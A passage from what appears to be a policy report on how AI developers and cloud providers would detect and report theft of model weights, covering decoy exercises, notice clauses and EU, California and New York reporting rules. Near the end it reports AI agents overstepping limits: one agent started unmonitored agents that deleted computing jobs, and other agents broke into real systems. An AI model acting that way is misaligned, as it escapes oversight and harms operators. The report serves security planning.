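Joint exercises would test whether any of this works. The provider could plant a decoy weight file that no program needs to open, then have its staff copy it by a route an intruder inside the provider might use. Both companies would learn who noticed, how long the other took to hear of it, and whether the log recorded the copying. Datadog found the gaps in Copilot Studio's logs with a simpler test of this kind, but a customer acting alone cannot imitate an intruder inside the provider. The decoy could also stay in place, since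 any later read of it would justify a call between the companies.

An exercise would also raise the awkward question of who may cut the machines off from the network, and on how much evidence, if an alert suggests that someone is copying the weights. The rule that caught Storm-0558 had raised false alarms before, and acting on a false alarm here could take a service with millions of users offline. But if the companies wait for certainty, someone may finish copying the weights. A middle course is to reduce outbound traffic sharply at the first serious alert and shut down only if evidence from the next few hours supports the alert.

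Contracts matter most for the second hosting arrangement, where the developer may depend entirely on the provider to learn of a theft. Cloud companies' standard terms usually promise notice without undue delay once the provider becomes aware of a breach. Under such terms, Okta could have argued that it became aware only when it found the service account, more than two weeks after the first customer's report. A better clause would require notice within a set number of hours after a credible report from anyone. The provider could then warn the developer that it was investigating, without admitting a breach.

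The largest developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly private and may already contain such clauses. The companies could publish the terms on breach notice with little downside. Investors in an AI developer could then see whether it would hear of a theft in hours or in weeks, and smaller developers could ask for the same terms.

### When the law requires a report

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on the safety and security part of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, developers that sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the five days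 begin when the developer becomes aware that its model is involved.

That start date is open to dispute. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, another law firm's guide, the code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. An analyst who sees an odd read of a weight file may not be "aware" of a theft until an investigation ends, possibly weeks later.

The code could also make developers think about their cloud providers in advance. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* explains that developers must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. A developer could use that list to tell regulators whether its security is meant to stop an intruder who has taken over part of its cloud provider.

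California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, and 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A government could copy a leading model and study it quietly for years without the developer having to report a critical safety incident. If someone eventually used the model to hurt people, the developer would still have to connect the harm to the theft.

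New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It covered the theft of weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. The 72 hours began when the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which addresses the problem of awareness well. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill kept the 72-hour limit but brought the act closer to California's law.

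All three place the duty on the developer, and the legal deadline starts when the developer knows of a theft. If a thief copies the weights from an account that only the cloud company can see, the deadline does not start until the cloud company tells the developer, however long it has known. When the deadline starts therefore depends on the contract between them. Legislators could close this gap by requiring any company that stores another's weights to warn the owner within a fixed time of suspecting a theft.

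### Strong teams and close ties

Frontier developers may well do better than the 21 organisations that missed Storm-0558. They employ specialists, know that states want their models, and spend enough on computing to get an engineer on the phone. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so these providers stand to lose money if the weights are stolen. Such a developer would probably not have waited 17 days as BeyondTrust did.

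Their record in 2026 is mixed, though. In April an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks without the company noticing. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

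Another case began inside the company when an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources, ai.rud.is reports. The agent started other, unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, and it cannot confirm what the agent was trying to do because there is no record to check. If an agent or an intruder had copied files instead, no jobs would have gone missing to alert Anthropic.

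Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems to a wrong setting in an evaluation environment that a supplier ran. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face published its account of the attack.

None of these incidents involved weight files, which the developers guard more closely than contractors' keys or test environments, so the incidents are weak evidence about how a theft of weights would go. But they count against the assumption that a well-funded AI company sees everything that happens on its own systems or its suppliers'.

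Close ties would shorten only part of the delay. State also had close ties to Microsoft, which began work the day State made its report but still took ten days to discover the forgery. A developer with a direct line to Amazon's security team could report its suspicion within minutes, but would then have to wait for Amazon to find out what had happened.

Smaller developers have fewer protections. They usually accept the provider's standard contract, may have nobody on duty at the weekend, and are more likely to share machines with other customers. Foreign states may be less interested in their models, but criminals could still find them worth stealing for ransom.
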